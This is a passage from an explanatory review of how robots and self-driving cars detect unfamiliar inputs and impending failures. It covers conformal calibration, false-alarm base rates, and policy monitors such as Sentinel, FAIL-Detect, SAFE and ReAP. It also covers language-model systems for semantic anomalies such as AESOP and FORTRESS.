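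Speed is another obstacle. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 60 km/h travels 128 m in that time. De Martino and colleagues sped up PixOOD from about 4 images per second to up to 75 on a small computer suited to vehicles. However, they reached that speed on images reduced to a width of 640 pixels, and measured the 87.46 score at the full width of 2,048 pixels.

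### Other robots and a second sensor

*FlowCLAS* also includes a test for space robots, with 22,324 simulated images of the International Space Station, some containing a foreign object. The paper's detector reached an average precision of 88.4, compared with 80.8 for UNO. The older flow-based detector that did worse with richer features dropped from 29.2 to 13.5 in this test.

A legged robot can use the same kind of detector to decide where to walk. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter, 2020) treated ground that a robot had already crossed as normal, so nobody had to label dangerous terrain. The best detector combined colour images with depth and the slope of the surface, and had an AUROC above 95%. Treating all unfamiliar ground as unsafe is cautious, but it also keeps the robot off harmless ground it has never crossed.

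A robot can use disagreement between its sensors as another score of how unfamiliar a scene is. A drawing on the road may look like an obstacle in a camera image, while lidar depth measurements show a flat surface. In fog, radar can receive a strong echo from a stopped truck that the camera can't see. Engineers have to allow for ordinary disagreements, such as the radar echo from a metal manhole cover.

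Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each detect 95% of unfamiliar objects and each raise a false alarm on 5% of normal frames. If their errors are independent, requiring an alarm from both cuts false alarms to 0.25% but lowers the detection rate to 90%. Accepting an alarm from either raises the detection rate to 99.75% and false alarms to 9.75%. Errors are rarely independent, since conditions such as heavy rain can disrupt both sensors.

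### Setting the threshold from normal runs

Developers can choose a threshold without any examples of strange inputs by using conformal calibration. They record normal runs that they haven't used for training and give each run a score, for example the highest score of any of its frames. With $n$ runs and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where

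$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 39 runs and a target of 5%, $k$ is 40 × 0.95 = 38, so the threshold is the 38th smallest score. If a new normal run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 39th or 40th, and the chance of that is 2 in 40, or 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores and any quality of detector, but a 5% target requires at least 19 runs and a 1% target at least 99.

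The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 39 runs that the developer might have recorded. For any one set, the long-run rate may be higher or lower, with about a 9% chance that it exceeds 10%. Recording more runs narrows this spread.

Calibration bounds the rate of false alarms but not the rate of misses. If a flooded road gets the same score as a dry one, the car will drive into the water even though the false-alarm rate is within its bound. The bound also holds only if conditions match those of the calibration runs. A drone calibrated in summer may raise an alarm on nearly every flight after the first snow. The bound then no longer applies, but the alarms may be a useful sign that conditions have changed.

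### One real alarm in 530

When abnormal frames are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false, whether it runs on a robot or searches recorded data. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is abnormal, and a detector catches 95% of abnormal frames but also flags 5% of normal ones. In 10,000 frames, it will raise an average of 0.95 real alarms and about 500 false ones, so only about one alarm in 530 is real. At ten frames per second, that is a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

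This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because researchers choose images that contain obstacles. In ObstacleTrack, obstacles cover about 0.12% of the pixels and the rest of the road about 39%. When SAFe detects 95% of the obstacle pixels, it wrongly flags 0.04% of the road pixels (its FPR95), which gives about seven correctly flagged pixels for each false one. If only one frame in 10,000 contained an obstacle, the same rates would give almost 1,400 falsely flagged pixels for each correct one.

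One remedy is to have the robot react only after three consecutive frames raise alarms. If errors in different frames are independent, this lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.0125% and the catch rate to 86%, and about two in five of the remaining alarms are real. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause another. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of recurring in the next frame, 3.2% of normal frames still complete a run of three false alarms, and only about one alarm in 370 is real.

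Waiting longer removes more brief errors but leaves less time to react. At ten frames per second, a car at 60 km/h travels 3 m between the first alarm and the third, and 48 m between the first and the thirtieth. That is slightly more than the braking distance in the flooded-road example. Filtering also can't remove a false alarm that persists, such as one caused by an unusual building that stays in view for a whole street. Developers have to add such cases to the training data.

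### When detection can't be learned

More training data doesn't always solve the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that if normal and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, no learning algorithm can get as close as desired to the best available detector in every case, however much normal data it has.

For example, suppose two towns have the same normal images, some of which show dark, wet asphalt. The only unfamiliar events are fallen branches in the first town and frequent floods in the second, and the floods look exactly like wet asphalt to the camera. An algorithm that learns only from normal images will produce the same detector for both towns, but the best detector ignores dark patches in the first town and may have to flag them in the second. The algorithm must therefore be wrong in at least one town, however many normal images it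 gets.

Fang and colleagues also showed that learning can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, but that it is possible under narrower conditions, such as when there is no overlap, the set of possible inputs is finite and the set of models is rich enough. Practical detectors can still be useful, but they depend on assumptions about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like.

Some developers make such an assumption by pasting objects from everyday photos into street images and training the detector to flag them. In an experiment with a smaller version of the *FlowCLAS* detector, this and related changes to the training raised average precision on Fishyscapes from 62.6 to 80.7. The gain should carry over to real obstacles that resemble the pasted objects, but it may not carry over to something as different as a flood. Delić and colleagues used no pasted objects, and neither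 did *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which reports an average precision of 92.8 on unusual objects in SegmentMeIfYouCan. Both methods rely on large networks already trained on broad image collections, which may well have contained many of the objects that count as unknown in these tests.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

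The main objection to all these detectors, already raised against density, is that unfamiliar input may be harmless. Sinha and colleagues point out that it is often unclear how a method that does well on a test set of strange images would affect a robot's behaviour. Their example is a drone whose bird detector has learned only from land birds and then meets waterbirds. If the drone avoids anything that flies, failing to recognise a duck makes no difference, and an alarm that forced it to land would only cause trouble. They argue that a monitor should use information from all of the robot's software to predict whether the robot will make poor decisions.

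Familiar input can also be dangerous. Every score in this section may stay low on a street where a parked car hides a child. The scores may also stay low for a semantic anomaly, such as a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, if the detector scores each object separately. A robot arm may see an ordinary cup on an ordinary table and still close its gripper a centimetre too high. To catch this error, a monitor has to examine the arm's actions as well as its camera images.

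## How can a robot tell that its own actions are about to fail?

A monitor that only detects unfamiliar inputs can badly mispredict whether a robot will succeed. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two simulated mobile arms that had to close a box. When the box's size and proportions were changed beyond the training data, the arms still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors that compared image features with those of normal runs flagged all of these successful runs. A more useful monitor has to estimate whether the whole system will fail at its task.

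### Perception errors that affect a car's path

In a self-driving car with separate modules, a monitor can check how a perception error affects the planned path. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that runs after a perception monitor has detected an error. The method builds a plausible alternative version of the surroundings and compares the risk of the car's current plan there with its risk in the surroundings as the car perceived them. This comparison determines whether the car needs a safety manoeuvre.

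Suppose the perception module reports an empty road, but the monitor flags a possible missed pedestrian. If the pedestrian would be stepping off the kerb ahead, the plan might have a 0.1% risk of collision in the perceived scene and a 20% risk in the scene with the pedestrian. If the pedestrian would be behind a fence, the risk might be 0.1% in both scenes, so the car can carry on despite the same perception error. A much smaller error can be more serious, such as misplacing a parked truck by half a metre when the car plans to pass it with 40 cm to spare.

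The method can't score an error that the perception monitor misses. It also depends on the alternative scene. If both versions show a flooded road as dry asphalt, the plan looks equally safe in both. The method also needs a description of the scene and a separate plan, which an end-to-end policy doesn't have. Researchers have looked for warning signs in the actions of robot arms that use such policies.

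### Many right actions for one scene

Most of the arm policies in this section learned by imitating human demonstrations. If some people reach around a cup on the left and others on the right, both paths are correct, but their average would hit the cup. Developers therefore use generative policies, which produce one of several possible action sequences. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random numbers and gradually refines them into a sequence of movements, so different random numbers can lead to different sequences.

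This makes the spread of the sampled actions a poor warning of failure. If half the sequences pass 10 cm to the left of the cup and half pass 10 cm to the right, the standard deviation is 10 cm although all of them are safe. If they all lead to within a centimetre of the same point beside the cup, the standard deviation is tiny, but the arm will miss. In the box-closing test, an alarm based on this spread detected only 26% of failures.

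### Sentinel: overlapping plans and progress

Agia and colleagues' monitor, Sentinel, has one check for erratic behaviour, called STAC, and another for a robot that acts consistently but makes no progress. STAC uses the fact that these policies predict more actions than they carry out before predicting again. A policy might predict 16 actions, carry out the first eight and then predict another 16. The last eight actions of the old plan then cover the same period as the first eight of the new one.

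STAC samples many plans each time and measures the distance between the old and new distributions over the shared moments. If the policy was evenly split between left and right and still is, the distance is close to zero. If it was going left and is now going right, the distance is large. With $D_i$ as the distance at the $i$-th replanning, the score after $j$ replannings is the running total

$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} D_i$$

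STAC sets its threshold by conformal calibration on the final totals of successful runs. Adding up the distances lets STAC detect jitter too slight to stand out at any one step, but it also delays the alarm. Suppose a successful run takes 20 steps and adds 0.5 at each, and the threshold is 12. If the policy becomes erratic after step 10 and the distances double to 1, the total doesn't pass 12 until step 18.

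STAC is unlikely to catch an arm that stalls or confidently puts an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also prompts a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is failing, given the video so far, a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled arm but too slow for one swinging towards a shelf.

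The table gives the share of failures caught, the false-alarm rate and the mean time from the start of the rollout to the alarm. For the box task, the mean time covers only the changed boxes.

| Test | STAC | Video check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, simulated | 99% / 6% / 14.7 s | 77% / 9% / 21.0 s | 100% / 13% / 14.3 s |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | 80% / 10% / 9.8 s | 90% / 0% / 12.9 s | 100% / 10% / 9.6 s |

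In other simulated tests, where most failures were a steady lack of progress, STAC caught only 44%, while the two checks together caught 93%.

The chair test had only ten failed and ten successful rollouts. A detector that catches all ten failures could still have a true detection rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Agia and colleagues also calibrated STAC for this test on ten runs, which is too few to guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate. The lowest false-alarm rate that ten runs can guarantee is one in 11, or 9%.

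The times in the table don't show how long before the failure the alarm came. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia's dissertation (2026), describes his monitoring methods as detecting "impending failures". The 2024 paper claims less, stating that Sentinel aims to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

### FAIL-Detect: learning from successful runs

Sentinel needs only successful runs for its calibration. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, also used successful runs to train a monitor. They point out that even a simple task can fail in varied ways. When putting a square on a peg, the same policy sometimes failed to pick up the square, sometimes dropped it, and sometimes left it tilted on the peg.

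The FAIL-Detect method first turns what the robot observes or plans into a score. Of the nine scores tested, a new one called logpZO was the most consistent. Like some of the image detectors, it uses a normalizing flow, but one trained on observations from successful runs. The score is the sum of the squares of the numbers that the flow outputs. If the flow output only two numbers, familiar observations would score 2 on average, and an observation converted to (3, 4) would score 25.

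These observations include the state of the arm and gripper, so they also reflect what the robot has just done. When the gripper loses the square, the next observation no longer resembles those from successful runs, and the score jumps.

The second part of FAIL-Detect is a threshold that varies over the rollout. A score may normally be low while an arm moves through free space and high while it grasps something, so a single threshold would be too loose for one phase or too strict for the other. The threshold at time $t$ has the form

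$$\delta_t = \mu_t + q\,m_t$$

where $\mu_t$ is the mean score of successful runs at that time, $m_t$ measures how much they vary, and $q$ is the same for the whole rollout. With $q = 1.5$, a mean of 2 and a variation of 1 give a threshold of 3.5 during the approach, while a mean of 8 and a variation of 3 give 12.5 during the grasp. A score of 6 is then an alarm only during the approach.

Developers choose $q$ using the largest value of $(s_t - \mu_t)/m_t$ in each held-out successful run, where $s_t$ is the score. If they instead set a 5% false-alarm rate separately at each moment, 64% of successful runs with 20 independent moments would have at least one false alarm.

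Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, with 2,000 rollouts, and on two real tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 rollouts. In some of the simulated tests, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through, as if someone had bumped it. In the real towel-folding task, they pulled at the towel while the robot was folding it, or crumpled it in advance and put a spatula beside it. In the real spill-wiping task, they replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one.

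The balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever score did best in each case. They also don't distinguish missed failures from false alarms. A monitor could reach 76% by catching 57% of failures with 5% false alarms, or by catching 95% with 43% false alarms.

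LogpZO usually raised its alarm before a successful run would have ended. STAC, which Xu and colleagues tested without the video check, usually raised its alarm after that time, when a person could already see that the robot hadn't finished. STAC also took 1.45 seconds per step because it sampled 256 plans, while logpZO took about 0.04 seconds.

A more basic problem is that thresholds set on normal runs may not work in new conditions. When Xu and colleagues changed the starting conditions on the real robot but kept those thresholds, most of the methods raised many more false alarms, and some flagged almost every successful run. The robot moved more slowly and jerkily in the new conditions even when it succeeded. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions is meant to correct for this, but no such runs exist for a corner case that nobody has anticipated.

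### SAFE and SAFECAST: reading the policy's features

A vision-language-action model can perform many tasks, so training a separate monitor for each would be a lot of work. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) found that these models' internal features contain information about success and failure that carries over between tasks. (SAFE is unrelated to the road-obstacle detector SAFe.) At every step, a small network trained on both successful and failed rollouts converts these features into a single score for the likelihood of failure.

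Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on tasks left out of its training, in simulation and on real robots, with the models OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. They report that SAFE had the best trade-off between accuracy and detection time among the methods they compared. Later researchers who used SAFE as a baseline got more mixed results.

In *SAFECAST* (August 2026), Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues tried to make SAFE work better under changed conditions. They ran the policy again with extra objects in view or reworded instructions, and added these rollouts to the data for training and calibrating the monitor. They then tested the monitor under other changes, including new objects, different lighting and altered starting positions.

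The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect monitor scores 1.

| Setting | Always predicting failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings, but with π0 on the real robot it scored well below a rule that always predicts failure. That rule scores well here because about 60% of the real rollouts failed, but it is useless in practice because the robot would never do anything. The scores are averages over thresholds with nominal false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%, most of which no operator would accept. At a nominal rate of 10%, SAFECAST scored 0.30 with π0 on the real robot and 0.69 with π0-FAST.

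When Rajaprakash and colleagues added rollouts with a wider range of visual and language changes, detection was generally worse than with extra objects and reworded instructions alone. Training a monitor in simulation and calibrating it on real rollouts was more promising. That monitor reached an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of real data.

### ReAP: scoring an action in advance

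A robot arm may be in a normal position above a mug when its policy proposes twisting the gripper too far. A monitor that checks only the current image can't detect this error until the arm moves. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, October 2026) therefore checks the proposed action as well as the image.

ReAP first trains a detector to convert camera images into a compact summary and then into a risk score between 0 and 1. Nobody has to mark when a failure began, because the target score is 0 throughout a successful rollout and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. A second network, the predictor, takes the current summary and the proposed actions and estimates the summary that will follow. The detector's last layer then scores this estimate. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk passes its threshold.

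Liu and colleagues give raw counts for one threshold setting in LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. With OpenVLA, ReAP caught 62 of 75 failures and raised 21 false alarms in 75 successes. Of those 62 failures, the predictor alone caught 17 and the detector alone caught four. With π0, ReAP caught 51 of 60 failures and raised only three false alarms in 90 successes. Of those 51 failures, the predictor alone caught four and the detector alone caught nine.

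The proposed actions matter to the predictor. When Liu and colleagues gave it actions from a different rollout of the same task, its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 76% to 67%. It's less clear that looking further ahead matters. For OpenVLA the predictor looks only one step ahead, and for π0 its alarms came at almost the same time whether it looked one step ahead or ten. The proposed actions may help partly because they are themselves a sign that the policy is already going wrong.

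### Early alarms and correct alarms

An alarm can prevent a failure only if it leaves the robot enough time to react. Suppose a robot's arm will knock a glass off a table in two seconds, and the robot needs 0.3 seconds to compute the alarm and 0.5 seconds to stop the arm. The monitor then has 1.2 seconds to collect evidence. An alarm after the glass has fallen may still be useful for starting a cleanup. In Xu and colleagues' examples, FAIL-Detect raises its alarm as the square slips from the gripper or as the arms drop a hammer. That may be early enough for the robot to try again, but it would be too late to save a glass from breaking.

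One way to reward early alarms is balanced time-weighted accuracy, which Liu and colleagues use as their main measure:

$$\text{bTWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{caught}}\left(1-\frac{t_i}{T_i}\right) + \frac{N_{\text{quiet}}}{N_{\text{succ}}}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of the first alarm in a failed rollout of length $T_i$, and $N_{\text{quiet}}$ is the number of successful rollouts without an alarm. A failure caught 30% of the way through counts as 0.7, and one caught at the end counts as 0. A monitor that always raises an alarm at the start scores 0.5, and so does one that never raises one. ReAP scored between 0.65 and 0.78 in four simulated settings and was the best in each, while the strongest competitors scored between 0.58 and 0.76.

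This measure doesn't account for when the robot began to fail. Liu and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model mark the approximate onset of each failure in LIBERO-10. The table shows how early each monitor's alarms came relative to that onset, as a percentage of the rollout's length. A minus sign means the alarms were late on average. The false-alarm rates follow from the balanced accuracies and the numbers of failures caught. All figures are averages over five threshold settings. RND is another score from the FAIL-Detect comparison, and FIPER combines a measure of how unfamiliar the observations are with a measure of how uncertain the actions are.

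| Monitor | Trained on failures | OpenVLA: caught / false alarms / lead | π0: caught / false alarms / lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | No | – | 94% / 78% / +7.6 |
| logpZO | No | 30% / 24% / −7.4 | 84% / 12% / −9.7 |
| RND | No | 67% / 24% / −13.8 | 84% / 9% / −4.4 |
| FIPER | No | 68% / 7% / −48.7 | 85% / 12% / −17.7 |
| SAFE | Yes | 49% / 12% / −5.0 | 84% / 11% / −1.9 |
| ReAP | Yes | 81% / 27% / +8.1 | 78% / 5% / +4.5 |

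STAC's early alarms mean little, because a monitor that goes off in 78% of successful runs will usually go off before a failure too. Its false-alarm rate in the box-closing test was only 6%, so results for one policy and set of tasks may not hold for another. FIPER had the best balanced accuracy with OpenVLA, but its alarms came almost half a rollout after the failure began. ReAP's alarms came about 43 steps before the failure began in rollouts of 535 steps, but it also raised false alarms in more than a quarter of successful runs. Its false alarms were much rarer with π0. These timings are averages over caught failures only, and they depend on a model's estimate of when each failure began.

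Developers can trade accuracy for earlier alarms by changing the monitor's training labels, without changing its design. When Liu and colleagues trained SAFE with the label "failure" at every step of a failed OpenVLA rollout, its balanced accuracy was 80%, but its alarms came on average 93% of the way through the rollout, counting missed failures as 100%. With labels that rose gradually, the average alarm came earlier, at 64%, but balanced accuracy fell to 69%. A simple timer would be a useful comparison for all these methods, because many failed rollouts run until the time limit, and a late alarm may show little more than that the robot is taking too long.

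As with unfamiliar frames, most alarms are false when failures are rare. If a robot fails in one rollout in 100, then at ReAP's raw rates about one alarm in five would be real for π0, and about one in 35 for OpenVLA. An operator could accept one real alarm in five if each alarm only paused the arm for a second, but probably not if each one called a person.

### New tasks and real robots

Monitors trained on failures had no consistent advantage in the LIBERO-10 results. With π0, RND had a slightly higher balanced accuracy than SAFE or ReAP, although it was trained without any failures. ReAP's main advantage was earlier alarms.

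The advantage nearly disappeared on new tasks. Liu and colleagues trained the monitors on seven of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, using OpenVLA, and tested them on the other three. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for RND and 65% for SAFE. ReAP's results varied by 7 percentage points between training runs, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. The test was also easier than a truly new task would be, because the researchers set the thresholds using successful runs of the three test tasks. ReAP carried over better to a new policy. When trained on OpenVLA's rollouts, it reached 82% balanced accuracy on π0's, compared with 87% when trained on π0's own.

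On a real two-armed robot, Liu and colleagues tested each monitor on 40 rollouts per task. The table gives the balanced accuracy.

| Task | STAC | logpZO | FIPER | SAFE | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 61% | 65% | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| Stacking plates | 72% | 89% | 76% | 89% | 90% |
| Picking up cubes | 55% | 63% | 80% | 68% | 80% |

ReAP was the best or tied for the best in all three tasks, though by small margins for the cloth and the plates. Each task needed its own trained monitor and between 40 and 200 recorded training rollouts, including failures. That is practical for an arm that repeats one task, such as stacking plates, but harder for a household robot with hundreds of tasks. Collecting the same kind of data for a drone would mean letting it crash or simulating the crashes.

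Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms but let the robot carry on, so they could compare all the monitors on the same rollouts. The tests therefore don't show how many failures the alarms would have prevented. Stopping an arm mid-movement can also cause a failure, for example if it is holding a plate over the edge of a table.

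## Can language and vision-language models recognise misleading situations?

Tesla's Autopilot has disengaged because of a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, and Teslas have braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such cases semantic anomalies, in which every object is familiar but the combination or context is misleading. The camera software arguably identified the traffic lights and stop signs correctly, but the car was wrong to treat them as instructions.

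A detector that measures distance from the training images can easily miss a truck carrying traffic lights. Those images contain plenty of trucks and traffic lights, so a picture with both may look ordinary. A detector based on the network's uncertainty can also miss it, because the network identifies each object correctly and with high confidence. The scene is unusual because the lights are on the truck. A large language model, trained on vast amounts of text, may have learned that lights on a truck are cargo.

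### From camera image to written list

Elhafsi and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to test whether a language model could recognise misleading situations. Twice a second, an object detector that accepts written labels compared the camera image with a vocabulary of objects paired with phrases such as "near the road". The resulting list went into a prompt for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had to answer four questions about each object: whether it is common to see while driving, whether it can influence the car's behaviour, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe or unpredictable manoeuvre. The model then labelled the scene normal or anomalous. The prompt included a worked example in which a car might mistake a pedestrian's green balloon for a green light.

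The simulated car obeyed every stop sign and traffic light it detected. In every staged edge case, it stopped somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of a junction. The table compares the language model with two older detectors. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, and the other, SCOD, estimates the uncertainty of the car's object detector.

| Monitor | Stop sign on billboard | Traffic light on truck | Strange object | False alarms |
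|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| Language model, given a correct object list | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |

The strange objects, such as an elephant in the next lane, aren't semantic anomalies in the strict sense.

The scoring was generous because an anomaly counted as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view, whereas false alarms were counted at every reading. A monitor that went off at random in 22% of readings would catch 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds, the same as the language model's overall catch rate. The language model probably did better than chance, though, because the Mahalanobis detector had almost the same false-alarm rate under the same rule and caught only 48%.

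Even so, at two readings per second, a 22% false-alarm rate produces a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds. Many of these came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a nonexistent billboard. With a correct list of objects, the rate fell to 8%, or one false alarm about every six seconds.

The language model also can't tell when the list from the car's object detector is wrong. When Elhafsi and colleagues used it to look for the detector's errors, it caught 9% of them with a false-alarm rate of 42%. SCOD caught 80% with a false-alarm rate of 46%, so a car would need both kinds of monitor.

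### A confusing object and a confused robot

In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm used a learned policy, CLIPort, to put coloured blocks into bowls. Elhafsi and colleagues added either an unrelated object or a lookalike, such as a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks. The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the unrelated objects, compared with 51% and 24% for a detector based on reconstruction error.

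These alarms didn't predict failure. With a lookalike on the table, the language model flagged 113 of the 136 rollouts that failed (83%), but also 103 of the 114 that succeeded (90%). Its prompt included an instruction to flag any similarity "just in case", which explains some of the false alarms. The policy was also erratic, failing in about 30% of rollouts with no added object and often reaching for empty parts of the table. A monitor given only the objects on the table can identify what might confuse a more consistent robot, but this robot often failed for other reasons.

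### A fast alarm and a slow judgement

A moving robot can't wait for a language model to write out its reasoning. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) therefore split the work between two models in AESOP, the system described in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*.

The first model only raises the alarm. It converts the written scene description into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar meanings. Developers store the embeddings $e_i$ of normal scenes in advance, and the robot compares the current embedding $e_t$ with them:

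$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

The score is −1 if the scene matches a stored one exactly and rises as the closest match becomes less similar. In the tests, Sinha and colleagues used the five closest matches and set the threshold so that about 5% of the stored normal scenes would exceed it. Although this is still a distance score, it can catch the truck because the phrase "traffic light on a truck" describes how the two objects are related, which a comparison of images may overlook.

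After an alarm, a larger language model receives the description and a list of possible interventions, such as landing in a field. It chooses one of them or lets the robot carry on.

The planner keeps the interventions available in the meantime. Several times a second, it computes a path to the goal and an escape path to each of several safe regions. It requires all the escape paths to use the same control inputs $u$ for the first $K$ time steps, where $K$ is the longest time the larger model may take:

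$$u^i_{t:t+K} = u^j_{t:t+K} \quad \text{for all escape paths } i, j$$

The paths can then split only after the answer arrives. Suppose a drone could land in a field or a parking lot. If it flew on at 2.5 m/s while waiting 1.5 seconds for an answer, it would travel almost 4 m and might no longer be able to reach the field. With the constraint, it usually slows down and descends so that it can still reach both sites.

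Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights with a dangerous anomaly, using a 4-second planning horizon and allowing 1.5 seconds for the language model to answer. AESOP, which keeps escape paths open and accounts for this delay, reached the region the model chose in every flight. A planner that kept escape paths open but ignored the delay did so in 23% of flights, and one that started planning an escape only after the answer arrived did so in 15%.

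They also measured how long each step took with the small computer on a real drone, which queried the two GPT models over a network.

| Step | Mean time |
|---|---|
| Detecting objects | 0.025 s |
| Embedding with a small model (MPNet) | 0.028 s |
| Embedding with a larger model (Mistral) | 0.32 s |
| Planning | 0.023 s |
| Written reasoning by GPT-3.5 | 3.10 s |
| Written reasoning by GPT-4 | 18.88 s |

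The real drone had to land on a red box. When another drone was already on it, AESOP diverted the landing to a blue box, and when both boxes were occupied, it sent the drone to a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the alarm, but GPT-3.5 correctly let the landing continue. These demonstrations covered a few situations, so they don't give an error rate.

In a test on written scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 with written reasoning intervened in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5, the model used on the real drone, intervened in 82% of the dangerous anomalies and 28% of the harmless ones. GPT-4 took about 19 seconds, six times as long as GPT-3.5, and a car at 60 km/h travels 315 m in that time.

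### What the guarantee assumes

Sinha and colleagues proved that if an escape path exists at the start, the robot will always have at least one, and that it will reach the region the larger model chooses within one planning horizon of the alarm, plus one time step. The proof assumes that:

- the robot moves exactly as its model predicts, so a strong gust could break the guarantee;
- the larger model answers within $K$ steps (the 1.5 seconds in the simulation would usually have been too short for GPT-3.5 on the real drone);
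- the robot can stay in each safe region indefinitely, as a landed drone can.

The guarantee covers reaching the chosen region, but not a missed alarm, a poor choice or a supposedly safe roof that is on fire. Sinha and colleagues also leave open what the robot should do if the answer comes too late.

The fast alarm is less reliable when its object lists contain errors or the route is new. On the simulated billboards and trucks, embeddings from Mistral caught 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms when given correct object lists, slightly better than a version of GPT-4 that reasoned about the images. With lists from the object detector, Mistral's mean accuracy fell from 94% to 70%. When the researchers removed the routes with anomalies from the stored normal data, so that the test routes were new, Mistral's false-alarm rate rose to 19%. The rate for an alarm that embedded the images directly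 rose from 5% to 57%, because it also reacted to harmless differences in how the new routes looked.

A written list can also leave out the hazard. If the object detector misses deep water, the description of a flooded road will read like that of an ordinary street.

### Reasoning before the emergency

A robot can also do the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) did this with a system called FORTRESS. While a drone flies normally, a vision-language model looks for places that fit a description such as "empty flat roofs", and the drone stores their coordinates. Another model lists general ways things could go wrong in these surroundings, such as "high temperature" or "worker injury".

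FORTRESS then uses embeddings to work out which places to avoid. For each type of failure $\varphi$, it calibrates a distance $\Delta_\varphi$ such that nearly all known safe descriptions are at least that far from $\varphi$. If $d$ is the distance between $\varphi$ and the description of whatever is near position $x$, the robot treats the position as unsafe when

$$\Delta_\varphi - d(x, \varphi) > 0$$

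Suppose the calibrated distance threshold for "worker injury" is 0.60. A ladder with a distance of 0.65 from "worker injury" would be safe to approach, but a person on a ladder, with a distance of 0.52, would not, even if "person" and "ladder" each appeared among the safe descriptions.

On the drone's computer, finding landing places took 5.8 seconds, listing failures took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds depending on the model, and calibration took about 4 or 5 seconds. After an alarm, the drone needed 0.011 seconds for a safety check and 1.28 seconds on average to plan a path. That is short enough for a drone that can hover, but a car at 60 km/h would travel 21 m in that time.

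Ganai and colleagues tested the safety check on written scenes for boats and cars and on data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. The table gives the balanced accuracy with three embedding models and with o3-mini, a reasoning model they asked directly.

| Model | Boat | Car | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
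| OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 83% | 83% | 87% |

Ganai and colleagues conclude that their method is more accurate than asking a reasoning model on the spot. At least one embedding model beats o3-mini in each of the three columns, but no single model beats it in all of them. A developer who chose Voyage AI because of the boat results would have got less accurate results on the legged robot than from o3-mini. To choose well, developers would need labelled dangerous scenes from their own robot, which are scarce.

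People still have to write the general fallback strategies for FORTRESS, and its stored goals and danger zones don't move. It could find an empty roof for a drone to land on, but Ganai and colleagues leave cases such as merging into moving traffic to future work.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

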